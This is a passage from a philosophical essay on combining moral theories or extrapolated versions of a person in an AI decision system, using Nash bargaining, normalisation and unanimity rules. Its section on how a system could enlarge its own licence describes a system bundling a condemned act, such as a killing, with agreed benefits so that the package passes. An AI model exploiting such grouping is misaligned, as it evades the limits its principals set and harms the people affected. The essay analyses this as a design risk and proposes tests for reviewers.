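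A broad method has to measure spread over some collection of possible decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting each possible decision by the person's *fundamental prior*, meaning the probability they would give to facing it before learning anything from experience. If the method used current beliefs instead, the scale would shift as the person learned more, and they could make a choice they knew they would later regret.

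Nobody can list all those decisions, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad methods are much harder to use. They say they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. But Ruth's designer needs a procedure, and would have to build the scale from a limited list of choices.

The result depends on which choices are on the list. Suppose the designer equalises the range of scores for Ruth's two versions. If the list contains only her home and her gift, she moves to her brother's town. If it also includes adopting a child, she stays in the city, because the home is 15 per cent of what the family version has at stake (6 points of 40) but 33 per cent of what the conservation version has (4 of 12). Equalising the variance gives the same two results.

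So someone still has to decide which choices to consider together, but only once, when they set the scale. This leaves less room for manipulation than drawing up a new agenda for every bargain. Once the scale is set, the system can take Ruth's choices in any order or grouping.

The designer must also choose how to measure spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, and argue that equalising their ranges fails to achieve this. In their example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two ranges are equal, lying to a murderer at her door counts as being as bad as those ten billion lives, so she may not lie to save her family.

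They tentatively favour equalising variance across theories, which reduces the influence of a theory that sorts nearly every option into two distant groups. Two formal arguments also support this method. First, a theory's standard deviation measures how far it is from being indifferent between all options, which is one way to understand how much influence it has. Second, equalising variance is the only method that gives every theory the same expected benefit from a small increase in its credence, measured on the scale the method produces.

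### Exchange rates from one broad bargain

A bargain can also supply the weights. The system solves one Nash bargain over as many choices as it can handle, works out how much weight each delegate's points had in the result, and uses those weights for later choices.

The Nash formula in effect adds up the weighted logarithms of the delegates' gains over the fallback. When a delegate's gain is *G*, one more point raises the logarithm by about 1/*G*, so a delegate with weight *p* has a rate of *p*/*G* per point. At these rates, no package or lottery has a higher total than the one the bargain selected. If one did, moving a small distance towards it would raise the Nash product, so the selected outcome would not have had the highest Nash product.

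*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on ways of scaling such scores, classes Nash bargaining as a *collective* normalisation, since each delegate's scale depends on what the others want. These are Jenny's rates:

| Utilitarian weight and fallback | Gains (utilitarian, common-sense) | Value of one utilitarian point in common-sense points |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, worst scores | 19, 19 | 1 |
| 60%, worst scores | 19, 19 | 1.5 |
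| 60%, random dictator | 7, 11 | 2.4 |
| 97%, worst scores | 19.4, 11.4 | 19 |

For example, in the third row the utilitarian delegate's rate is 0.6/7, about 2.4 times the common-sense delegate's rate of 0.4/11.

Jenny can now decide about the killing separately. Any single rate between 1/19 and 19 leads to the compromise, so she reaches it in the first three rows without considering the two choices together.

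In the last row, the killing is an exact tie. The broad bargain selected a 40 per cent chance of killing, and the rates don't preserve that number. A system that uses this method must therefore store the odds of any lottery as well as the rates.

The rates can also settle choices that the bargain never covered. Suppose Jenny later has to decide whether to break a promise. The utilitarian delegate scores breaking it 2 points higher than keeping it, and the common-sense delegate scores keeping it 4 points higher. She keeps it at the rates in the first two rows, but breaks it at the rate in the third, because 2 × 2.4 is more than 4. The choice of fallback therefore still affects her decisions after the bargain is over.

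A large new choice can make the old rates unsuitable. Suppose Ruth's system has bargained over her home and her gift but not the adoption. Each version has gained 6 points over its worst score, so their rates are equal. If the chance to adopt then comes up unexpectedly, the family version's 30 points outweigh the conservation version's 2 at the old rates, and their totals become 36 and 6.

Neither version could do better without hurting the other. But the conservation version did worse than it would have with one bargain over all three matters, where it got 10, or with a separate coin toss over the adoption, where it got 7.

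A designer should therefore reset the rates when a new choice is large compared with the gains they were based on, or when the weights, the fallback or the estimates of stakes change. Resetting is more urgent when the earlier decisions were close. Jenny's compromise holds across a wide range of rates, but Ruth's division of the home and the gift holds only for rates between 2/3 and 3/2.

If the new calculation counts what each version has already won, the conservation version's points become six times as valuable as the family version's. If Ruth's home came up for decision again, she would move back to the city. Resetting the multipliers restores some balance, but choices made before and after the reset then use different multipliers, so the versions can miss trades between those choices. Whoever picks the reset date can also favour one version. It would be safer to fix the conditions for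 a reset before anyone knows which version will benefit.

### What the bargaining axioms cover

Economists have also studied whether bargaining gives consistent results when people divide the bargaining into parts. Some of their conditions don't solve Jenny's problem, because they cover dividing one negotiation into stages rather than settling separate issues.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, used a condition called *step-by-step negotiation*. The parties first bargain over some of the possible outcomes, then over all of them, with the first agreement as the fallback. The condition requires the final result to be the same as if they had bargained over all the outcomes at once. The rules that Kalai characterised with this condition raise everyone's gains in fixed proportions until no further increase is possible. These rules require a common scale for measuring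 gains, since otherwise equal gains would have no meaning.

In Kalai's second stage, every option is still available. If Jenny's delegates first agreed to two coin tosses, they could replace both with the compromise. But when the issues are separate, the delegates settle the killing before they start bargaining over the money.

Suppose the delegates apply an equal-gains rule to each of Jenny's choices separately, treating the scores in her table as being on a common scale and measuring gains from the worst scores. For the gains from the first choice to be equal, the chance *q* of killing must satisfy q × 1 = (1 − q) × 19, so *q* is 95 per cent. The same calculation gives the extinction work only a 5 per cent chance of the money. Each delegate then scores −8.1, much worse than the 0 from two coin tosses. If the delegates instead apply the rule once to all four packages, each scores 9. Kalai's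 condition therefore does not make it safe to bargain over issues separately.

Two parties who don't yet know what they will be able to achieve might wait for news before agreeing. In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, Perles and Maschler (1981) developed a solution under which both always prefer to agree immediately. Its central condition, *super-additivity*, requires that each party get at least as much from bargaining over two problems together as from bargaining over them separately.

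This condition does apply to separate issues when the delegates' scores add up, and it means that bundling never hurts anyone. Under Perles and Maschler's rule, each party starts at its own favourite efficient outcome and concedes towards the other's. The rate at which the conceding party loses, multiplied by the rate at which the other gains, is always the same, and they settle where they meet.

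In Ruth's case, if the versions have equal weight and the fallback is their worst scores, one Nash bargain over both the summer and the bicycle gives the family version 93 per cent of the summer. Under Perles and Maschler's rule, however, each version first gives up its favourite bicycle for the one they both like, because it loses little by doing so. They then concede parts of the summer from opposite ends and meet in the middle, as they would in separate bargains.

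The grouping can still matter, since Jenny's delegates would move from two coin tosses to the compromise, but no delegate has a reason to oppose a larger unit. *The Maschler-Perles Solution* (Rosenmüller, 2004) describes this rule as the only super-additive one with the usual covariance properties, which ensure, among other things, that rescaling a party's scores makes no difference.

The rule works only for two parties. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that the axioms contradict one another when there are three. The rule also treats the two parties as equals, so it would need changing to handle weights of 60 and 40 per cent.

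Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, examined whether a group should choose before or after it resolves an uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether Ruth faces a choice about her home or one about her gift. Under Myerson's *linearity* condition, a plan made before the toss must give each party the average of what it would get from the two choices made afterwards. Myerson proved that any rule that satisfies this condition and never leaves a Pareto improvement available must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

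Facing one of two problems at random is different from facing both, but the arithmetic is almost the same, because the average of two sets of scores is half their sum. Myerson's theorem is therefore roughly the converse of the proof about Ruth's home and gift. A designer who wants efficient results that never depend on the grouping has little alternative to a sum with fixed weights.

A weaker condition, *concavity*, requires only that no party lose by planning in advance. Myerson proved that any efficient rule that satisfies concavity and ignores irrelevant alternatives must be utilitarian or egalitarian. The Nash formula is neither, and it fails the condition. In the example of Ruth's summer and her unused car, the conservation version got 1.5 points from separate bargains and 1.05 from a combined one. If a coin toss decided which matter came up, both figures would be halved, and the conservation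 version would still prefer to bargain after the toss.

### Extreme scores and unprotected shares

With fixed multipliers, a delegate with hardly any weight can decide the outcome if its scores are large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are still in the left-hand room. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has 1 per cent credence in a theory with a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, which scores the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room.

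Szabo and colleagues prove that this can always happen. Someone can add a theory with stakes high enough to determine the ranking, however small its credence. As remedies, they propose discarding the highest and lowest scores before averaging, or choosing the option with the highest weighted median. Both can send the robot to the left room. They acknowledge that the median has a drawback, because a theory with more than half the weight always determines the choice, however much is at stake under the others.

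These remedies also make the grouping matter again. Suppose three versions of Ruth have equal weight and there are three possible projects, each worth 5 points to a different version and −1 to each of the other two. If the system judges each project separately, the median rule rejects all three, because each has a median score of −1. If the system considers every combination, the rule adopts two projects, because any two together score 4, 4 and −2, and their median of 4 is the highest available. Discarding the top and bottom third of the weight gives the same results. A plain sum adopts all three projects either way, because each has a total of 3.

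A fixed sum also doesn't guarantee anyone a share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is dividing a charity budget and torn between a theory that favours relieving poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. But if each theory values every extra pound as much as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness either gives everything to one cause or is indifferent between all splits.

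Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this against the rule. The Nash formula would split James's budget, but it rates tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum as equally good, which most people who want to split would not accept. They suggest that either such people don't value every pound equally or splitting is not better after all.

The result would be the same for Ruth's gift. Suppose her versions value every pound equally, the whole gift is worth the same to each, and the weights are 60 and 40 per cent. The hospice then gets everything. If the family version's score is instead the square root of the hospice's share, maximising the weighted sum gives the hospice about 56 per cent. A sum with fixed weights can therefore share things out, but only when the versions' own scores favour sharing.

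This may not matter if the conservation version wins elsewhere. But if Ruth makes the same gift every year for ten years, the hospice gets all ten. A designer could guarantee the trust 40 per cent of the money over the decade, but then the system could no longer decide each year's gift separately.

### Weights that depend on the option

The multipliers must also stay the same for every option. Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil argue in *Accounting for Context* that multipliers should sometimes vary. The robot in their example has little computing power, so its forecasts are unreliable, and they give a theory less weight when its verdict on an option depends on those forecasts. A theory can then have one weight for the left room and another for the right.

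In the main example, the left room holds insulin for dozens of patients and the right room holds one unconscious person. Two forms of utilitarianism rank the left room higher. *Act utilitarianism* judges each act by its consequences, while *two-level utilitarianism* applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room comes from a rule, so it alone avoids the reduction in weight.

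| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot enters the right room, although both theories prefer the left. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men within departments but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. They conclude that this violation of the Pareto principle is not a fault.

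The comparison explains how the numbers reverse, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on them, because the result depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, its preference for the left room is just as strong, but the totals become 1 and 0, so the left room wins. If both rooms had the same weights, the subtraction would not change which room wins.

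Giving delegates different weights on different topics causes a related problem. Suppose a designer gives the utilitarian delegate 96 per cent of the weight on whether Jenny kills someone, and the common-sense delegate 96 per cent on where the money goes. The utilitarian delegate wins on the killing by 0.96 to 0.76, and the common-sense delegate wins on the money by the same margin. Jenny kills one person and helps the homeless, which leaves both delegates on −9 when they could each have had 9. If each topic keeps its weights, she gets this result whether she makes the choices separately or together, so a rule can be unaffected by grouping and still be terrible.

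We can often account for context without changing the weights. If the robot's forecasts are unreliable, each theory can average its score for the left room over the possible outcomes. Szabo and Modgil also describe Sally, whose AI assistant is helping her choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She usually wants good-value hotels, but this time she cares more about her carbon footprint because she will spend little time indoors. They treat this as a change in the weight of her moral views, but it is simpler to treat it as a change in stakes, since the hotel matters less on this trip. Her multipliers can then stay fixed, and her assistant can plan the holiday without reconsidering all her other choices.

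## Acting only where every version agrees

A sum with fixed weights sometimes overrules a version of Ruth completely, so a cautious designer may prefer the *unanimity rule*. Under this rule, the system departs from the default only when every version prefers the result. The rule needs no weights or common scale, because each version only has to compare the result with the default.

Acting only where every version agrees is also close to what Yudkowsky intended for a single person. In a later remark about the word "coherent", Yudkowsky said that an AI run on one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts. Where the extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable avenues open and not choose between them itself.

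Like the Nash bargaining of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the unanimity rule excludes any option that leaves a version worse off than the fallback. But it gives the system no formula for choosing among the remaining options.

### Single acts and packages

Suppose that by default Jenny will kill one person and give her money to the homeless, which both delegates score at −9. The table shows how much each delegate would gain or lose from a change.

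| Change from the default | Utilitarian delegate | Common-sense delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Let two die instead of killing one | −1 | +19 |
| Fund extinction work instead of the homeless | +19 | −1 |
| Both changes | +18 | +18 |

If the system considers one change at a time, one delegate vetoes the first and the other vetoes the second, so Jenny carries out the default. If it considers both together, each delegate gains 18 points, so the system may act. If the default were any of the other three combinations, every possible change would make at least one delegate worse off, and the rule would leave Jenny with the default.

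*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay about agents made up of several parts, illustrates the same problem with pizza toppings. John and David change their topping only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John refuses anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David refuses pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

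In the essay's remedy, John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. One kind of offer may come more often than the other, which could leave one of them worse off. The contract therefore applies each waiver only with a certain probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The essay concludes that committee members with vetoes have an incentive to make such contracts until the committee acts on a single ranking. For Ruth's versions, this would lead back towards fixed weights.

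In a comment, Elliott Thornley replied that the waste occurs because John and David judge each trade separately. They could keep their disagreements and still avoid the waste by rejecting any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better for one of them and no worse for the other. One of the essay's authors objected that an agent often doesn't know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain later offer as a gamble. Whether or not they know the later offers, John and David have to consider more than one trade at a time.

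Even when every version agrees on a sequence of choices, a veto on the first step can block it. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) discusses someone whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as a 10 to 80 per cent chance of rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and Bet B does the reverse. At 80 per cent, Bet A has an expected loss of $5, and at 10 per cent, Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50. If each probability in the range had a delegate with a veto, and the bets were voted on separately, the person would refuse both, although taking both guarantees a $5 profit.

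Elga argues that the person could not avoid this by assessing the bets as a sequence. Suppose Sally cares only about money and is now deciding on Bet B. She may have refused Bet A earlier, or nobody may have offered it to her. She stands to win or lose the same amounts from now on in both cases, so Elga sees no reason why having refused Bet A should require her to take Bet B when she would otherwise be free to refuse it. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

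Jenny's delegates face the same difficulty. Once she has let the two people die, the common-sense delegate has what it wanted and would gain a point by vetoing the donation to extinction work. A designer can make the agreement binding, but the system must then give the delegate's earlier consent to the package more weight than its present objection to one part of it.

### A unanimous package that includes a killing

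Delegates can also unanimously support a package that includes an act one of them condemns. Suppose Jenny will let two people die by default. She also has one dose of a drug, which will go to a stranger unless she gives it to her daughter. Either patient will die without it. The common-sense delegate scores saving the daughter 30 points higher than saving the stranger. The utilitarian delegate scores it half a point lower, because the stranger would live slightly longer.

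| Change from the default | Utilitarian delegate | Common-sense delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one instead of letting two die | +1 | −19 |
| Give the drug to the daughter | −0.5 | +30 |
| Both changes | +0.5 | +11 |

Each change fails by itself, but both delegates endorse the package, so the system may have Jenny kill someone. The killing compensates the utilitarian delegate for a loss of half a point. The unanimity rule also permits a deal with only a 51 per cent chance of the killing, which would be enough compensation and would raise the common-sense delegate's expected gain from 11 points to about 20.

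If the money is also undecided and would otherwise go to the homeless, funding extinction work is a harmless way to compensate the utilitarian delegate. Combined with giving the daughter the drug, it raises the utilitarian's score by 18.5 and the common-sense delegate's by 29. Considering more matters therefore adds a good package, but the rule still permits the bad ones. These include all three changes together, which raise the two scores by 19.5 and 10 respectively.

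The order in which the system considers the decisions can then determine whether somebody dies. Suppose it carries out the killing and the gift of the drug first, and considers the money afterwards. The common-sense delegate vetoes the extinction work to avoid losing a point, and the delegates end up with gains of 0.5 and 11. If the system had started with the drug and the money, they would have gained 18.5 and 29, and the common-sense delegate would have vetoed the killing. Both delegates do worse in the first sequence, even though every step in both sequences has unanimous support.

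### Whether endorsing a package endorses its parts

Someone could object that the common-sense delegate never endorsed the killing, because it would gain 19 points by removing the killing and keeping the rest of the package. But it would also gain 1 point by removing the extinction work from Jenny's original compromise. Every trade includes something that one side would prefer to leave out. If the system requires every delegate to endorse every part, it goes back to judging single acts, and the delegates can't trade.

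The more important difference is how much each delegate gives up. In the compromise, each gives up 1 point to gain 19. In the package with the killing, the common-sense delegate gives up 19 to gain 30. A designer could forbid a delegate to give up more than, say, a tenth of what it gains, which would allow the compromise and block the package with the killing. But that package would pass if giving the drug to the daughter were worth 200 points to the common-sense delegate and took only 0.05 points from the utilitarian delegate.

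Many people who hold common-sense morality would reject the scores themselves. They think no benefit can make up for a killing, not even saving a daughter's life, whereas scoring the killing at −19 implies that a large enough benefit could. Kaczmarek and colleagues make a similar point about pushing a man in front of a trolley. If someone instead dangled his legs over the track, so that he survived and only one of two strangers died, this would still violate his right against harm rather than partly respect it.

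If the prohibition is absolute, the common-sense delegate vetoes every package that includes the killing, however much the drug is worth. But an absolute prohibition weakens the delegate's position when the killing is the default, because the delegate will then accept almost any deal that prevents it. The prohibition also needs a rule about risk. Driving to her brother's town gives Ruth a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so a version that refused any added risk of killing would veto the visit. A version that accepts small risks needs a threshold, and many risks that are each below it can add up to more than it allows when the system settles them together.

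A designer also can't simply require that every version regard the chosen act as permissible. In the dinner example from Newberry and Ord, none of the three meals is permissible on all four of Kira's theories, so this rule would leave Kira without dinner. For the donor torn between fertility treatment and contraception, buying bed nets is wrong on both theories, because on each there is a better use of the money. But on both theories, the nets are still better than nothing. Compromises depend on such rankings, so a designer who wants any compromises has to limit absolute vetoes to a short list of acts.

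### How a system could enlarge its own licence

Suppose the changes a system could make are independent, and let gᵢ(k) be what delegate *i* gains or loses if the system makes change *k* instead of following the default. A package S has unanimous support if

Σ gᵢ(k) > 0 for every delegate *i*

where the sum covers all the changes in S. If the system may consider more changes, every package that passed before still passes, and new ones may pass too. The set of things it may do can therefore grow but never shrink. In Jenny's case with the drug and the money, none of the three single changes passes, but two of the three pairs do, and so does the package of all three. Each change, including the killing, is part of some package that passes.

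Agreed matters make this easier. Suppose Jenny won't call an ambulance for the injured cyclist by default, although each delegate values the call at 5 points. The system can offer a package of the ambulance and the drug for her daughter, worth 4.5 points to the utilitarian delegate and 35 to the other. The utilitarian would prefer the ambulance alone, but the rule compares the package only with the default. If the agreed matter were worth 20 points to each delegate, the system could add the killing and still leave them with gains of 21 and 1. A large enough agreed benefit can outweigh any loss with a finite score.

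The designer can stop this trick by making the system first carry out every action that has unanimous support when considered alone. Calling the ambulance then becomes part of the default, so it can't be used to win support for anything else. This does not block the package that combines the killing with the drug, because neither has unanimous support alone.

A terrible default widens the system's choices, as a large agreed benefit does. If Ruth will be homeless when her lease ends, all her versions may prefer every available home to the default, so the system could choose any of them. A system that waited until the last day would have more freedom than one that acted while she still had other options.

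How acts are grouped into packages matters for coherent extrapolated volition, even though the proposal doesn't require unanimity. Arbital describes the proposal in terms of what most people would predictably want. Yudkowsky's original essay also counted the strength of people's wishes, so a strong, consistent preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Under either test, people who oppose an act may support a package that contains it. A system that looks for agreement and also chooses the packages can therefore find support for acts that would fail on their own.

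One of Yudkowsky's rules would partly counteract this. He proposed that a system should need more consensus to steer people into a narrower range of futures, and less to prevent something. A package specifies the future more narrowly than any of its parts. Jenny's compromise selects one of four combinations, while a plan for thirty yes-or-no matters selects one of more than a billion. Packages that cover many matters would therefore need more support than single acts. When all the versions already agree, the designer would have to demand larger gains instead of more agreement.

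But Yudkowsky removed such rules from the starting design while revising the essay. He worried that requiring so much agreement could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

### What each limit would cost

A designer could list in advance which matters the system may combine, before anyone knows how the versions score them. The system then couldn't search for something to add to an unpopular act to make it pass. But the versions would also lose any trade that involves an unlisted matter. Suppose the list allows Ruth's system to combine her home with her gift but not with adopting a child. The system moves her to her brother's town and supports the trust, and the chance to adopt comes up later. With the scores used earlier, the conservation version vetoes the adoption because it would lose 2 points. Adopting and moving back to the city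 together would gain the family version 24 points and the conservation version 2, but the list forbids that package.

Limiting packages to reversible acts would rule out the killing but still allow Ruth to rent a room in her brother's town for six months. But letting people die is as irreversible as killing them, and Jenny can't recover a donation once the charity has spent it, so she would lose the compromise that was worth 18 points to each delegate. The parts of a reversible trade also have to be reversible together. If the trust spends Ruth's money and she then moves back to the city, the family version has given up the hospice for nothing. Keeping options open can also be expensive, since Ruth may have to pay rent on a flat she isn't using.

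The system could instead ask Ruth to approve each package. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred had heard a human helper's argument and still disagreed, his disagreement should settle the matter, though he added that different precautions apply to an AI. Requiring Ruth's consent would lose nothing when she readily agrees, but it would block trades that she couldn't understand, or that she refused because of a mistake the extrapolation had corrected. Her answer might also depend on whether she saw the package as a whole or in parts, so the system should show her both and explain what each leaves out. Consent also covers only what is the person's own to decide. If Jenny approves a package that includes a killing, the person she would kill still has not agreed to it.

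In Jenny's case, the limit that gives up the least is to let each version veto a few grave acts. If the money is not available for trading, a veto on killing makes the delegates lose the 0.5 and 11 points they would have gained from the package with the drug. If the money is available, the veto leaves them with the harmless package. Compared with the package of all three changes, the harmless package gives the utilitarian delegate 1 point less and the common-sense delegate 19 more. The veto does not affect the original compromise.

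The veto has to apply to the default as well, or it would protect a killing that was already going to happen. Delegates must also not be allowed to trade away their vetoes, or the common-sense delegate could trade its veto for the drug.

Vetoes block more plans as the number of versions grows. If each version has an independent 2 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, ten versions will block it about 18 per cent of the time and a hundred will block it about 87 per cent of the time. A designer who ran more simulations of Ruth would get a system that acts less often, for reasons unrelated to her. Counting near-copies as one version and requiring a minimum weight for a veto would help, though the minimum would also exclude some low-weight versions with serious objections. If two versions veto opposite acts and no option remains, the system has to return the decision to Ruth.

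### A test for reviewers

None of these limits removes the need to check whether a decision depends on how someone grouped the choices. The following test is a proposal drawn from the arguments above, not an established procedure. A reviewer who has the versions' scores could:

1. Run the decision rule on each matter separately, then on different groupings of them.
2. Change the order, treating irreversible acts as final once the system has taken them.
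3. Add a matter on which every version agrees, and check whether any other result changes.
4. Repeat the runs with a different fallback.
5. Record which results stay the same, and which grave acts appear only as part of a package.

Three matters can be grouped in five ways, five in 52 ways, and ten in 115,975, so for longer lists the reviewer would have to test a sample of the groupings.

The table applies the first and fourth steps to Jenny, using the Nash formula with equal weights. In each cell, the first figure is the chance when the fallback is the random dictator, and the second is the chance when the fallback is doing nothing. Doing nothing means letting two die, giving the money to the homeless and leaving the drug to the stranger.

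| Matters settled together | Jenny kills | Extinction work gets the money | Daughter gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 0% | 50%, 0% | 50%, 0% |
| Killing and money | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 0% |
| Killing and drug | 100%, 100% | 50%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Money and drug | 50%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| All three | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The result for the drug is the most stable, because her daughter gets it whenever the delegates settle it together with another matter, whichever fallback the designer uses. The result for the money depends more on the fallback. The probability of the killing rises from zero to one when the delegates trade it against the drug instead of the money.

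The third step shows another weakness. Suppose the delegates settle only the killing and the drug together, and the fallback takes the worst scores from every option. Jenny is then certain to kill. If the reviewer adds the ambulance, which both delegates want, the chance that she kills falls to zero. If the fallback is the random dictator instead, she kills whether or not the ambulance is added.

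A reviewer shouldn't treat all the groupings as equally good evidence. When the delegates settle all three matters together, Jenny doesn't kill anyone under either fallback, and that bargain leaves no Pareto improvement among the three. This is a good reason to reject the killing. For a grave act with no such clear answer, the system should leave the decision to the person while they still have time to make it.

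A result can also be bad even if it stays the same however the decisions are grouped. When each topic had its own fixed weights, Jenny killed one person and funded the homeless whether she made the decisions separately or together. The reviewer therefore also has to search for packages of choices that every version would prefer to the final result, including packages the system was not allowed to consider.
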